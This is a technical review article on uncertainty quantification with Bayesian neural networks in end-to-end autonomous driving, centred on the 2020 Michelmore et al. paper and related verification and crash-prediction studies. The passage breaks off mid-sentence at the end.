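# Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving: The 2020 Paper by Michelmore, Wicker, Laurenti and Coauthors

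## The paper and the ideas it builds on

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, trained neural networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They measured how uncertain each steering decision was and used that measurement to slow or stop the car before a crash. In their main test, the car drove towards a stationary vehicle in a place outside the training data. The estimated probability that the car stayed safe was 0.00 with steering alone and 0.90 with the stopping rule, each with an error margin of 0.05.

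The six authors, Rhiannon Michelmore, Matthew Wicker, Luca Laurenti, Luca Cardelli, Yarin Gal and Marta Kwiatkowska, all worked in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Oxford. They posted the paper online in September 2019. The International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) accepted it in January 2020, and the conference version appeared that September. Michelmore has since changed surname to Falconmore, and has written a doctoral thesis, *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI* (Falconmore, 2022), with a chapter on the same work. In the thesis, Falconmore reports programming the framework, running all the experiments and writing most of the paper, but devising the framework and its safety definitions jointly with others.

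The paper combines Gal's research on uncertainty in deep learning with work from formal verification, the branch of computer science that looks for mathematical guarantees about how a system behaves. Gal's research began at Cambridge, where Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, found a way to get uncertainty estimates from ordinary neural networks with little extra computation, and it continued at Oxford. In formal verification, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), including Laurenti and Wicker, had estimated how likely an image classifier's output was to change when someone altered the image slightly, in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*. The driving paper reuses that study's three training methods and one of its bounds on estimation error, and applies them to a moving car instead of a single image.

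Other researchers had already applied Bayesian neural networks to driving. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018) proposed one for an end-to-end controller, and Michelmore and her co-authors cite work in which an ensemble of them drove a one-fifth-scale car around an oval track. They found that earlier work lacked an analysis, with a stated margin of error, of whether such a controller is safe to deploy.

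### End-to-end control and the obstacle ahead

Engineers usually split a self-driving system into separate programs that find the lane markings, plan a path and turn that path into steering. An end-to-end controller replaces these with a single neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The best-known example is PilotNet, from the chip maker NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained it on road images, with the human driver's steering at each moment as the only training signal. They argued that a network that optimises all the steps together should outperform one built around intermediate goals chosen by people.

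The design makes the system harder to check. Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017) point out in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* that PilotNet has no hard boundary between the layers that pick out features of the road and the layers that steer. An inspector therefore cannot test a lane detector on its own. NVIDIA's later retrospective, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), lists whether the approach can scale to production among the project's open questions.

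Uncertainty is easier to handle with a single network. In a system of several components, an error in one can affect those that follow, so McAllister, Gal and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each component should pass its uncertainty on to the next. An end-to-end controller doesn't need this step, because any uncertainty in the network's output applies directly to the steering command.

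Michelmore and her co-authors motivate the work with a car that meets an obstacle in the middle of the road. Passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good, so the controller might assign half the probability to a steering value of −0.5 and half to +0.5. A common training objective, the squared loss, penalises an action by the square of its distance from the correct one. Steering straight ahead, at 0, gives a loss of 0.25 whichever side is correct. Committing to one side gives a loss of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5. The squared loss therefore favours the mean of the two angles, which steers the car towards the obstacle.

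The controllers in the paper's experiments choose the most likely of a fixed set of steering classes instead of averaging, which rules out this exact failure. A near tie can still be dangerous, however. Falconmore describes a controller that alternates between left and right in successive moments and so wiggles along a roughly straight line into the obstacle. In both cases the steering command alone gives no warning, because the same command can come from a narrow distribution or from one split in two.

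### Networks with a distribution over their weights

Training an ordinary neural network means finding one value for each of its weights, the numbers that determine how it transforms an input. Many other sets of values might have fitted the training data just as well, but the finished network contains no record of them. A classifier's last step, the softmax function, converts raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers resemble confidence scores, but Gal and Ghahramani showed that they can mislead. In their illustration, an input far from all the training data receives probability 1 for one class because the fitted curve keeps rising in that direction.

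A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights in place of fixed values. The modeller starts with a prior, a distribution p(w) chosen before training, typically a Gaussian centred on zero. The training data D then turn the prior into the posterior by Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Bayes' rule raises the probability of weight settings that explain the data well and lowers the probability of the rest. Its denominator is a sum over every possible setting of the weights. No formula gives that sum for a neural network, so every practical method approximates the posterior and draws samples from the approximation.

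Each weight sample sets every weight, so it yields an ordinary network. Running the same camera image through a few dozen sampled networks shows how much their steering differs. Both safety measures in the paper use these sampled networks. Probabilistic safety is the chance that the car stays within safe limits for a whole run when driven by the controller that combines the samples. Real-time decision confidence is the share of samples that steer close to the chosen action on a single image, which measures how much they agree.

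The paper compares three ways of producing the samples.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by treating the network's weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape. The landscape's height is the negative logarithm of the posterior, so more probable weights lie lower. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for a number of small steps (ten in the driving paper), and then accepts or rejects the end point as the next sample. After many repetitions, with the early samples discarded, the distribution of the samples approaches the true posterior. HMC is the reference method of the three because it assumes nothing about the posterior's shape. It is also the slowest, and Michelmore and coauthors found it the hardest to train and too inefficient to scale beyond small datasets.

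Variational inference (VI) approximates the posterior over the network's weights with a simpler distribution. The version here gives each weight its own independent Gaussian and adjusts the means and widths to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions. Sampling then takes one random draw per weight, but independent Gaussians cannot represent two weights that must rise and fall together, or several separate clusters of good settings.

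Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) needs the least computation of the methods. Dropout was originally a way to reduce overfitting by switching off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training this way amounts to a form of variational inference, and they proposed leaving dropout on after training. Each run of the network then uses a different random selection, which counts as one weight sample. The method works on any network already trained with dropout. Its weakness is that the dropout rate affects the amount of uncertainty it produces, and finding a good rate normally takes a long search. The driving paper avoids the search by using a variant from *Concrete Dropout*, by Gal, Hron and Kendall, that learns the rates during training. The learned rates were 0.1, 0.08 and 0.08 for the three layers concerned.

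### Model uncertainty, noise and mutual information

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty in a model's predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as that produced by a grainy sensor, and collecting more images from the same sensor does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which weights are right, and it shrinks as training data accumulate. A network trained only on motorways should have high epistemic uncertainty on a dirt track. Kendall and Gal also found that a model of the noise alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data, so a car in an unfamiliar place needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The division has critics, as the title of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows, but the driving paper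 relies on the usual version.

To isolate model uncertainty, the paper uses mutual information. The formula appears in a forerunner on crash prediction by Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. It starts from entropy, which measures how spread out a set of class probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c, summed over the classes c

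Take T weight samples, and let p₁, …, p_T be the class probabilities that each gives for the same image. Mutual information is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies:

I = H((p₁ + … + p_T)/T) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_T))/T

Suppose there are two classes, left and right, and two weight samples. The first sample gives (0.99, 0.01) and the second (0.01, 0.99). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69. Each prediction is nearly certain and has an entropy of about 0.06. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.64, which is close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. If both samples instead give (0.5, 0.5), the average still has an entropy of 0.69, but so does each prediction, and the mutual information is 0.

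If human drivers in the training data passed the obstacle in the road on either side equally often, every sampled network may learn to give left and right a probability of 0.5 each. Mutual information is then zero, even though the choice of side is uncertain, because all the samples give the same probabilities. It rises only when different samples favour different sides. It also ignores the order of the classes, so a split between two neighbouring steering angles scores as high as a split between hard left and hard right, although the first hardly matters to a driver. Decision confidence takes the distance between angles into account, which is one reason to use the two measures together.

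### The simulator, the data and the network

All the experiments run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with towns, traffic and adjustable weather. The controller receives images from one camera at the front centre of the car and outputs only a steering angle, so any slowing down has to come from rules outside the network.

The authors converted the images to greyscale and shrank them to 64 by 48 pixels. Each image then had 3,072 numbers, about a thirteenth as many as the 66 by 200 colour images in the 2018 study. CARLA records steering on a scale from −1 to 1, and the authors sorted the values into intervals of 0.1, which turned choosing an angle into a classification problem. They cite evidence that networks often do better on such tasks by choosing among classes than by predicting a continuous number. Classification also makes it possible to compute mutual information, since the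 formula above needs class probabilities.

The training data came from three recorded scenarios: a right turn on a roundabout, a straight stretch of road, and a straight stretch with a stationary vehicle on it. A person drove some of the recordings, and CARLA's autopilot, which has access to the full state of the simulated world, drove the others. All the recordings used the "clear noon" weather setting. This narrow range is useful for the experiments because any other weather or place counts as unfamiliar. However, a controller's failure in the rain is little evidence of how a controller trained on rain would drive.

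The network is a modified PilotNet. The original has nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers that scan it for visual patterns, and three fully connected layers. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the original's size as about 250,000 weights, which is small for an image network. Michelmore and her co-authors replaced its single steering output with one output per steering class, followed by a softmax.

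Only the last layers of the network are Bayesian. The convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer have fixed weights, which are the same for every sample. MC dropout acts on the final three layers, while VI and HMC each place distributions over the weights of four fully connected layers that follow the fixed layers. For VI, the fixed layers come directly from the network trained with MC dropout.

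Keeping some layers fixed makes the computation manageable, and HMC in particular would struggle with a full image network. But it limits what the uncertainty estimates can cover. If the fixed layers turn an unfamiliar scene into features that resemble a familiar one, all the sampled networks receive the same misleading input and may well agree on a wrong answer. It also makes the methods harder to compare. VI uses features from MC dropout training, and MC dropout randomises three layers while the other two methods randomise four, so a difference in driving between the controllers may not be due only to the quality of the posterior approximation.

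## Two probabilities of safety and the guarantee on their estimates

Michelmore and colleagues model the car and its surroundings as a random process that advances in discrete time steps. The state x_k at step k includes the position, velocity and acceleration of the car and of every other vehicle, pedestrian and obstacle on the map. The controller has no access to this state. It receives a noisy camera image, the observation o, which a policy π turns into an action. The simulator then produces the next state. Traffic, weather and other variables make this transition random, so two runs with the same controller can end differently.

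The controller combines the predictions of its weight samples into one action. The policy has no memory, so this action depends only on the current image, and it is deterministic, so the same image always leads to the same action. The authors assume only that they can simulate the process as often as they like and that its runs have well-defined probabilities. They need no equations for how the car moves.

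### Probabilistic safety and decision confidence

Probabilistic safety applies to a whole run. Choose a safe set X of states, such as all positions inside the lane, and a time horizon T. Then

η₁ = P(x_k is in X for every step k from 0 to T, given π)

A single step outside X makes the run unsafe, even if the car recovers. The authors call a policy δ-safe if η₁ is at least δ. η₁ depends on the safe set, the horizon, the mix of traffic and weather in the simulated runs, and how closely the simulator resembles a real road. A controller with a constant 1% chance of leaving the safe set in each ten-second interval has an η₁ of 0.99 over ten seconds and about 0.55 over ten minutes.

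Real-time decision confidence applies to one image. Let f^w(o) be the steering output of the network with sampled weights w, and let ε be a tolerance. Then

η₂ = P(|f^w(o) − π(o)| ≤ ε), where w varies over the posterior

For η₂, the image stays fixed and only the weights vary. Suppose the car approaches an obstacle and ε is 0.1. Of every 100 sampled networks, 55 steer to −0.5 and 45 steer to +0.5. A controller that picks the most common angle has an η₂ of 0.55. A controller that takes the average steers at −0.05, almost straight ahead, and has an η₂ of 0 because no sampled network steers within 0.1 of that angle.

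η₂ measures only how closely the sampled networks' outputs agree, so an action with a high η₂ can still be unsafe. The definition includes no safe set, no other vehicles and no later time steps. The sampled networks share their fixed layers, and they can all steer into a wall. A low η₂ can also be harmless, for instance on a wide, empty road where many steering angles would work.

Agreement also depends on how well the posterior approximation represents the model's uncertainty. When Cardelli and colleagues allowed larger changes to an image, the probability of a stable output changed gradually with HMC and VI but dropped sharply from 1 to 0 with MC dropout, as if the network's weights were almost fixed. They suggested that MC dropout may underestimate model uncertainty in such conditions. A driving controller with the same fault would have a high η₂ on images where η₂ should be lower.

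### The number of samples

Both probabilities are averages of a yes-or-no variable, which makes them easy to estimate. η₁ is the average score over all possible simulated runs, where a run scores 1 if the car stays in the safe set throughout and 0 otherwise. For η₂, a weight sample scores 1 if its steering lies within ε of the chosen action and 0 otherwise. Each estimate η̂ is the fraction of ones among n independent samples.

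A standard inequality, which the authors call a Chernoff bound, limits how far such a fraction can stray from the true value η:

P(|η̂ − η| > θ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nθ²)

Requiring the right-hand side to be less than γ and solving for n gives the condition in the paper:

n > (1/(2θ²)) ln(2/γ)

Reducing the error bound θ takes many more samples than reducing the error probability γ by the same factor, because the number of samples n grows with the square of 1/θ but only with the logarithm of 1/γ.

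| Error bound θ | Error probability γ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,844,440 |

The condition holds for any network and any simulator because it requires only independent samples with scores of 0 or 1. It also fixes n before the experiment starts, so all the simulations can run in parallel.

Michelmore and her co-authors report their safety estimates with a margin of ±0.05 but do not state γ, the maximum probability that an estimate is off by more than the margin, so the guarantee is incomplete. This margin requires at least 738 runs per estimate if γ is 0.05, but only 278 if γ is 0.5, which would allow the error to exceed the margin up to half the time.

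The guarantee covers only sampling error. For η₂, it means the estimate is close to the value under the approximate posterior, which may differ from the value under the true one. With HMC, there is also the problem that each sample depends on the one before. Drawing at random from a stored set of HMC samples restores independence, but the guarantee then applies to that stored set.

### Rare crashes

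A margin of 0.05 is too coarse for the crash rates that matter on a road. An estimate of 1.00 ± 0.05 is consistent with both a controller that never crashes and one that crashes once in 25 runs. Narrowing the margin to 0.001 takes about 1.84 million runs, or three and a half years of simulated driving if each run lasts a minute. Even that margin is too wide to distinguish a crash rate of one in 10,000 from zero.

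The formula is this weak because it has to hold for every value of η, including values near 0.5, where the observed fraction varies most. When no run fails, an exact calculation gives a much tighter limit. If the true crash rate is p, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 738 runs, that chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.004. So after 738 runs without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate at 95% confidence is about 0.4%, compared with 5% from the general formula. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 at the same confidence takes 2,995 safe runs.

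With the exact calculation, showing that crashes are moderately rare takes a manageable number of runs, but showing that they are very rare still takes a great many. After n runs without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million runs. A single crash among them raises the limit by more than half. A small batch of runs can also be crash-free by luck. For example, a controller that crashes on average once in 1,000 runs has a 48% chance of completing 738 runs without a crash.

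### Sampling that stops early

Cardelli and colleagues, who developed the method for image classifiers, had a stronger reason to use fewer weight samples, because they ran a formal verifier for each one. This program checked whether any image in a whole set of altered images changed the output of the network with those fixed weights by more than a chosen limit. Each check gave one yes-or-no result. In their tests on handwritten digits, analyzing one image took 120 seconds on average.

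Michelmore and coauthors used bounds from the mathematician Pascal Massart, which require fewer samples than a fixed formula when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. These bounds depend on the probability being estimated, so the algorithm keeps a confidence interval for it and recomputes the interval after every sample. It then calculates how many samples the Massart bound requires for that interval, and stops once it has taken that number or the number given by the fixed formula, whichever is smaller.

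With θ and γ both at 0.075, the fixed formula requires 292 samples. The Massart bound requires at most 181 if the whole interval lies above 0.9, and at most 171 if it lies below 0.1. For probabilities between about 0.23 and 0.79, the fixed formula requires fewer samples. Michelmore and her co-authors mention sequential schemes like this one but chose the fixed formula because it gives the sample size in advance.

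### Confidence on every camera image

Decision confidence has to be available while the car is moving, which allows far fewer samples. With 128 network passes per image and a γ of 0.05, the formula gives a margin of about ±0.12. This margin is larger than the 0.1 gap between the driving paper's two warning thresholds for η₂, 0.7 and 0.6.

γ applies to each image separately. Thirty seconds of driving at 20 images per second gives 600 estimates, and with a γ of 0.05, up to 30 of them on average could miss their margin. The simplest way to be 95% confident that all 600 are within their margins is to use 0.05/600 as the γ for each image. The margin with 128 passes then widens to about ±0.20, and a margin of ±0.05 would require 2,018 passes per image.

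A warning system, however, only needs to determine whether η₂ is above or below a threshold. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, propose rules that stop sampling once there is enough evidence for a particular decision. One rule determines whether any class's average probability reaches a chosen threshold. An ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if someone checks it after every sample and uses the result to decide when to stop. Denoodt and Hess therefore use confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid at all sample counts simultaneously.

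They tested the rule for finding the most likely class on a standard set of small photographs, with a cap of 200 samples per image. The rule used 48.6 samples on average and agreed with a 1,000-sample reference on 99.8% of images. Matching that agreement with a fixed number of samples took 136 per image. Each image took 0.253 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, which is slow for a car, but the driving controller is a much smaller network and would take less time per pass.

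The method saves samples on easy images. A quarter of the photographs needed 183 samples or more, and about a tenth reached the sample cap without a guaranteed answer. On a road, the ambiguous images would include those of an obstacle the car could pass on either side, so the longest delays would come when the car has the least time to spare.

### Bounds that hold with certainty

However many samples an experimenter takes, the estimate may still miss its margin. Several of the driving paper's authors later developed bounds that hold with probability 1, given the posterior approximation, in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023). That paper describes the driving paper's bounds as statistical, meaning that they hold only with a chosen probability.

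The technique first appeared in work by Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Despite the title, the quantity they bound is not η₁. It concerns the outputs of a network and not the path of a car. For a set T of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, they define

P_safe = P(f^w(x) is in S for every x in T)

The set T might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. T is infinite, so testing individual images cannot cover it. Cardelli and colleagues had already covered such sets by running a verifier on each sampled network, but they could check only finitely many networks. The 2020 method checks whole regions of weights at once.

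The algorithm draws one weight sample and widens it into a box, with an interval around each weight. It then passes the box of weights and the box of inputs through the network together. For example, if a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between 2 and 3, their product lies between 1.8 and 3.3. Adding up such intervals layer by layer gives a range that is certain to contain every possible output. If this range lies inside S, every network in the weight box is safe for every input in T.

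The algorithm repeats this for many samples and adds up the posterior probability of the boxes that pass, counting overlaps only once. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on P_safe, because the algorithm treats all weights outside those boxes as unsafe. A variant that tracks sloping lines instead of plain intervals gives tighter bounds, but took about five times as long on a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

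### Corrected results and larger networks

The 2020 study reported useful bounds for networks with more than a million weights, but an error in its code had inflated them. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) found the error in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, and two other experts identified it independently when asked to check the code. The published method was correct, but the code added up the probabilities of the boxes separately for each weight and only then multiplied across weights. For example, a network might have two weights and two safe boxes, one covering the lower half of both weights' distributions and the other covering the upper half of both. Each box has a probability of 0.25, so the correct bound is 0.5, but the faulty code would give 1.

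Batten and colleagues also explain why the bounds shrink as networks grow. A box that extends three standard deviations on either side of the mean covers 99.7% of one weight's distribution. With 1,000 independent weights, it covers less than 8% of the joint distribution. Extending the box to four standard deviations would raise this to about 94%, but it would also widen the range of outputs, making that range less likely to fit inside S.

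They start with a small box and expand it until it fails the check. A second version uses the network's gradients to stretch the box further in directions that seem safe. The table gives the average lower bound on P_safe, computed with the corrected code, for four of the handwritten-digit networks from the 2020 study.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Allowed change per pixel | Fixed-size boxes | Gradient-guided boxes |
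|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The largest of these networks has nearly two million weights, and neither method could certify anything about it. Batten and colleagues also tested an image network built much like the driving controller, with five fixed convolutional layers followed by three Bayesian ones. The average bound was 35.6%, even with no change to the image allowed.

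The 2023 study by Wicker and colleagues added upper bounds on P_safe, which can certify a network as unsafe as well as safe. They divided the inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, made up of 40 small networks, into 1.8 million regions. They certified 74% of the regions as safe, with P_safe above 0.98, and about 20% as unsafe, with P_safe below 0.05. The calculation took 61 hours. Sampling individual inputs could not have certified whole regions, because it would have left gaps between the inputs tested.

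They also certified a traffic-sign classifier with 471,000 parameters, which takes colour images close in size to the driving controller's greyscale ones. For 53.8% of the test images, they proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter a correct answer. For eight of ten nonsense signs, they proved that the network stayed uncertain on every image close to the original. This second guarantee would help a car that slows down when uncertain. But each certificate took about 34 seconds, and the network needed special training that reduced its accuracy to 72%. A version trained in the ordinary way reached 98%, but they could not certify any image for it.

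Theory gives some reason to expect Bayesian networks to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* that, under certain assumptions about the data, the average gradient that many attacks rely on vanishes for infinitely wide networks. Their theorem gives no bound for a particular finite network.

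### Certifying a sequence of decisions

P_safe covers one decision, whereas η₁ covers a whole run. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) extended certified bounds to sequences of decisions by bounding the probability that a system reaches a goal region within a fixed number of steps without first entering an unsafe state.

The calculation divides the possible states into cells and works backwards from the final step. Suppose the system has at least a 0.95 probability of reaching the goal from certain cells in the last step. If an earlier cell leads to such cells with a probability of at least 0.9, the probability of reaching the goal from that earlier cell is at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Repeating this back to the first step gives a lower bound for every starting cell. The method can also adjust a controller to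 raise the bound. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses dynamic programming to find controllers that are as safe as possible by this measure.

In this work the Bayesian network predicts how the system moves, and the controller is a separate policy. The guarantee therefore applies to the learned model and holds for the real system only as far as that model is accurate. The largest example was a car with a 25-dimensional state. A camera image in the driving experiments has 3,072 dimensions, far too many to divide into cells.

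In 2021, Lechner and coauthors came closer to the driving paper's design by using a Bayesian network as the controller. They looked for sets of safe weights and then removed all other weights from the posterior, which guarantees safety over an unlimited time. Batten and colleagues note that this approach works only for small networks. Certifying η₁ for an end-to-end controller would also require a bound on every camera image that could follow a given steering command, and a simulator like CARLA produces only one image at a time.

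## Using uncertainty to predict and prevent crashes

A bound on sampling error does not show that a network's uncertainty rises before a crash. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal had looked for that link in a 2018 study. They trained two modified PilotNets to drive at about 15 miles per hour in a simulator from the online school Udacity. One network predicted the steering angle as a single number, and the other chose among 200 classes, each a quarter of a degree wide. Both used MC dropout with 128 passes per image and ran fast enough on a desktop computer to process the simulator's six images per second. The first network crashed about twice per lap and the second up to once, which provided crashes to study.

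The first test used 200 images. On each one, a program drew a straight line from the car at the network's chosen angle, covering about three seconds of travel, and the authors marked the image unsafe if the line left the road. They compared uncertainty measures by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Mutual information scored 0.77. For the single-number network, the only available measure was the variance of its 128 predictions, which scored 0.64. The two scores come from different networks, so the gap may not be due to the measures alone.

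Mutual information also did better than the variation ratio, the share of passes that disagree with the most common class. This result doesn't necessarily count against the later paper's use of η₂, even though the variation ratio is almost the same as 1 − η₂ with a tolerance of zero. The classes are a quarter of a degree wide, so two passes can disagree over a difference too small to affect the car, while η₂ ignores differences within its tolerance.

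For the second test, the researchers let the car drive until it crashed, then examined the uncertainty in the seconds before. Uncertainty was most informative three seconds before the crash, when the car was about 20 metres away. At that point, a threshold of 0.501 on mutual information caught 73% of the crashes, but it also flagged 28% of the recordings of normal driving. In the first five crashes, mutual information first crossed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before the crash.

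A false-alarm rate of 28% is high for a car that spends nearly all its time driving normally. Suppose one moment in 100 falls three seconds before a crash. Out of 10,000 moments, the threshold would flag 73 of the 100 dangerous ones and 2,772 of the 9,900 safe ones, so fewer than 3% of the alarms would precede a crash. Michelmore and coauthors chose the threshold on the same recordings that gave these rates, which tends to make a threshold look better than it is. They described the results as preliminary.

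### Three warnings

In 2018 the research program only recorded uncertainty, but in the 2020 paper Michelmore and colleagues used it to control the car's speed. They placed the car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle on a single road in fixed weather, and built the warning system in two stages.

In the first stage, the car drove towards the obstacle repeatedly without intervention while Michelmore and colleagues tracked its uncertainty. They preferred these runs to stored test images because each steering command affects what the camera sees next, and images from another driver's route may show views that this controller would rarely reach. In the runs with VI, mutual information rose sharply as the car neared the obstacle.

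In the second stage, Michelmore et al. turned these observations into thresholds based on η₂, the share of weight samples that steer close to the chosen action, and on mutual information. If η₂ is below 0.7 but at least 0.6, the system issues a standard warning, and the car slows and alerts the operator. If η₂ is below 0.6, the system issues a severe warning, and the car brakes and asks the operator to take over. If η₂ is 0.7 or more but mutual information exceeds 0.45, the car only slows down.

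Suppose each weight sample is almost certain of one of two steering classes, and the two classes are further apart than η₂'s tolerance. Then η₂ is the share of samples that favour the more common class, and mutual information is close to the entropy of the split between the classes.

| Split of weight samples | η₂ | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.90 | 0.33 | No warning |
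| 75/25 | 0.75 | 0.56 | Slow down |
| 65/35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Slow down and alert the operator |
| 55/45 | 0.55 | 0.69 | Brake and hand over |

With only two classes, the mutual information warning covers a narrow band, from 70% to about 83% agreement. The band is wider when the minority samples are spread over several classes. If the 10% in the first row were spread evenly over five classes instead of one, mutual information would rise to about 0.49 and the car would slow down, although η₂ would still be 0.90.

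η₂ in turn can catch the case that mutual information misses, in which every sampled network gives left and right nearly equal probability. Small differences between the samples can still tip their most likely class either way, and η₂ then falls towards 0.5. If they all tip the same way, neither measure gives a warning.

Setting the two η₂ thresholds involves a trade-off between safety and autonomy. Higher thresholds make the car stop earlier and more often, so it drives through fewer doubtful situations.

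### The obstacle experiment

The estimated probability that the car stayed safe was 0.00 without the warnings and 0.90 with them. Each estimate has a margin of error of 0.05, so roughly 5% to 15% of runs with warnings still ended in a collision. In the environment where the car had trained, the estimate was 1.00, with the same margin, and the car never asked the operator to take over. This result matters because a car that brakes at every image would also avoid the obstacle.

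Stopping counts as safe in this experiment, so the 0.90 measures how often the car avoided a collision. A run in which it halted and waited for help scores the same as one in which it drove around the obstacle. That is reasonable for a last-resort system, but on a busy road a stopped car can itself be a hazard, and the operator has to be ready to take over.

The evidence is also narrow. The paper plots the uncertainty along the car's path for all three training methods, but shows the effect of the stopping rule only for VI. Michelmore and colleagues chose the thresholds after watching the car approach an obstacle in this set-up, and report no test of the same values on a second road or with a different hazard. The result shows that suitable thresholds exist for this scenario, but it is weaker evidence that someone could choose them in advance for a new one.

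It is also unclear how unfamiliar the obstacle was to the controller. Michelmore and her co-authors write that they trained it on safe human driving "in this scenario", and their training data include a straight road with a stationary vehicle. Yet they say the improvement occurred in "unknown conditions". If the controller had seen such obstacles before and only the place was new, the unfamiliar scenery may have caused some of the uncertainty. A run along the same road without the obstacle would have settled this, since stopping there too would have shown that the system was detecting new places rather than danger.

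The most important omission is a comparison with a simpler system. An ordinary network also produces a softmax probability for its chosen class, and a car could brake whenever that probability is low, although it can be misleadingly high on unfamiliar images. Neither the 2018 study nor the driving paper tested such a rule, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement required a Bayesian network. A comparison with a car that drove more slowly would also have been useful.

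### Braking on uncertainty in traffic and on a track

A later CARLA study, *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025), included the comparison with slower driving. Its controller produces 128 candidate paths for each scene using a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible path in a few steps. The car brakes when the speeds in the candidate paths vary by more than a fixed threshold.

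On a benchmark set in towns outside the training data, the braking rule cut collisions with other vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. The overall driving score, which combines route progress with penalties for infractions, rose from 76.4 to 78.1, a small gain compared with its standard deviation of about 5 points between evaluations. On a second benchmark with heavier traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the score dropped slightly because the car ran out of time more often. On the first benchmark, lowering the car's speed by 1 km/h throughout improved results about as much as the braking rule, but with more timeouts.

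These gains are far smaller than a rise from 0.00 to 0.90. One important difference is that Wintel and colleagues measured the spread of one network's plans rather than the disagreement between weight samples, but the test conditions probably explain much of the gap. The 2020 paper used a single hazard that the car hit every time without help. Mixed traffic produces many kinds of accident, and high uncertainty often comes from ordinary interactions with other cars. When Wintel and colleagues inspected the 100 most uncertain scenes from one evaluation, they found collisions in seven. They do not expect their fixed threshold to work in other settings.

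A tiered system has also run in real time on a real vehicle. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) fitted a student racing car with a classifier that predicts whether the track ahead is straight or bends, and how sharply. The car drives at full speed while the entropy of the prediction is below 2.2, slows in three steps as entropy rises, and cuts the throttle at 2.6. On a normal lap it slowed mainly at complex bends. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it stayed slow for long stretches and often came close to stopping. The paper reports speeds but not crash rates, so it is unknown whether the slowing prevented any accidents. A separate planner steered the car, so this tested the warning tiers but not an end-to-end controller.

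### False alarms and confident mistakes

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) ran the largest direct test of uncertainty as a crash predictor in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They used the Udacity simulator and the PilotNet design, under its earlier name DAVE-2. They tested their predictors on 265 failures from existing sets of simulations, counting a failure when the car left the track. Some failures happened in darkness, rain, snow or fog after the network was trained in sunshine. Others happened in normal weather, with networks that had been deliberately given training faults.

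They set their thresholds without using any crash data. They recorded uncertainty during normal driving, fitted a probability distribution to it, and placed the threshold so that only a small chosen share of normal driving, such as 1%, should exceed it. This suits a car that must handle hazards nobody has recorded, whereas the driving paper's thresholds came from runs towards the same obstacle used in the test.

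The study compares MC dropout with deep ensembles, which are groups of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Disagreement within the group serves as the uncertainty. The authors score each predictor by its recall, the share of failures that it catches, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. They combine the two as

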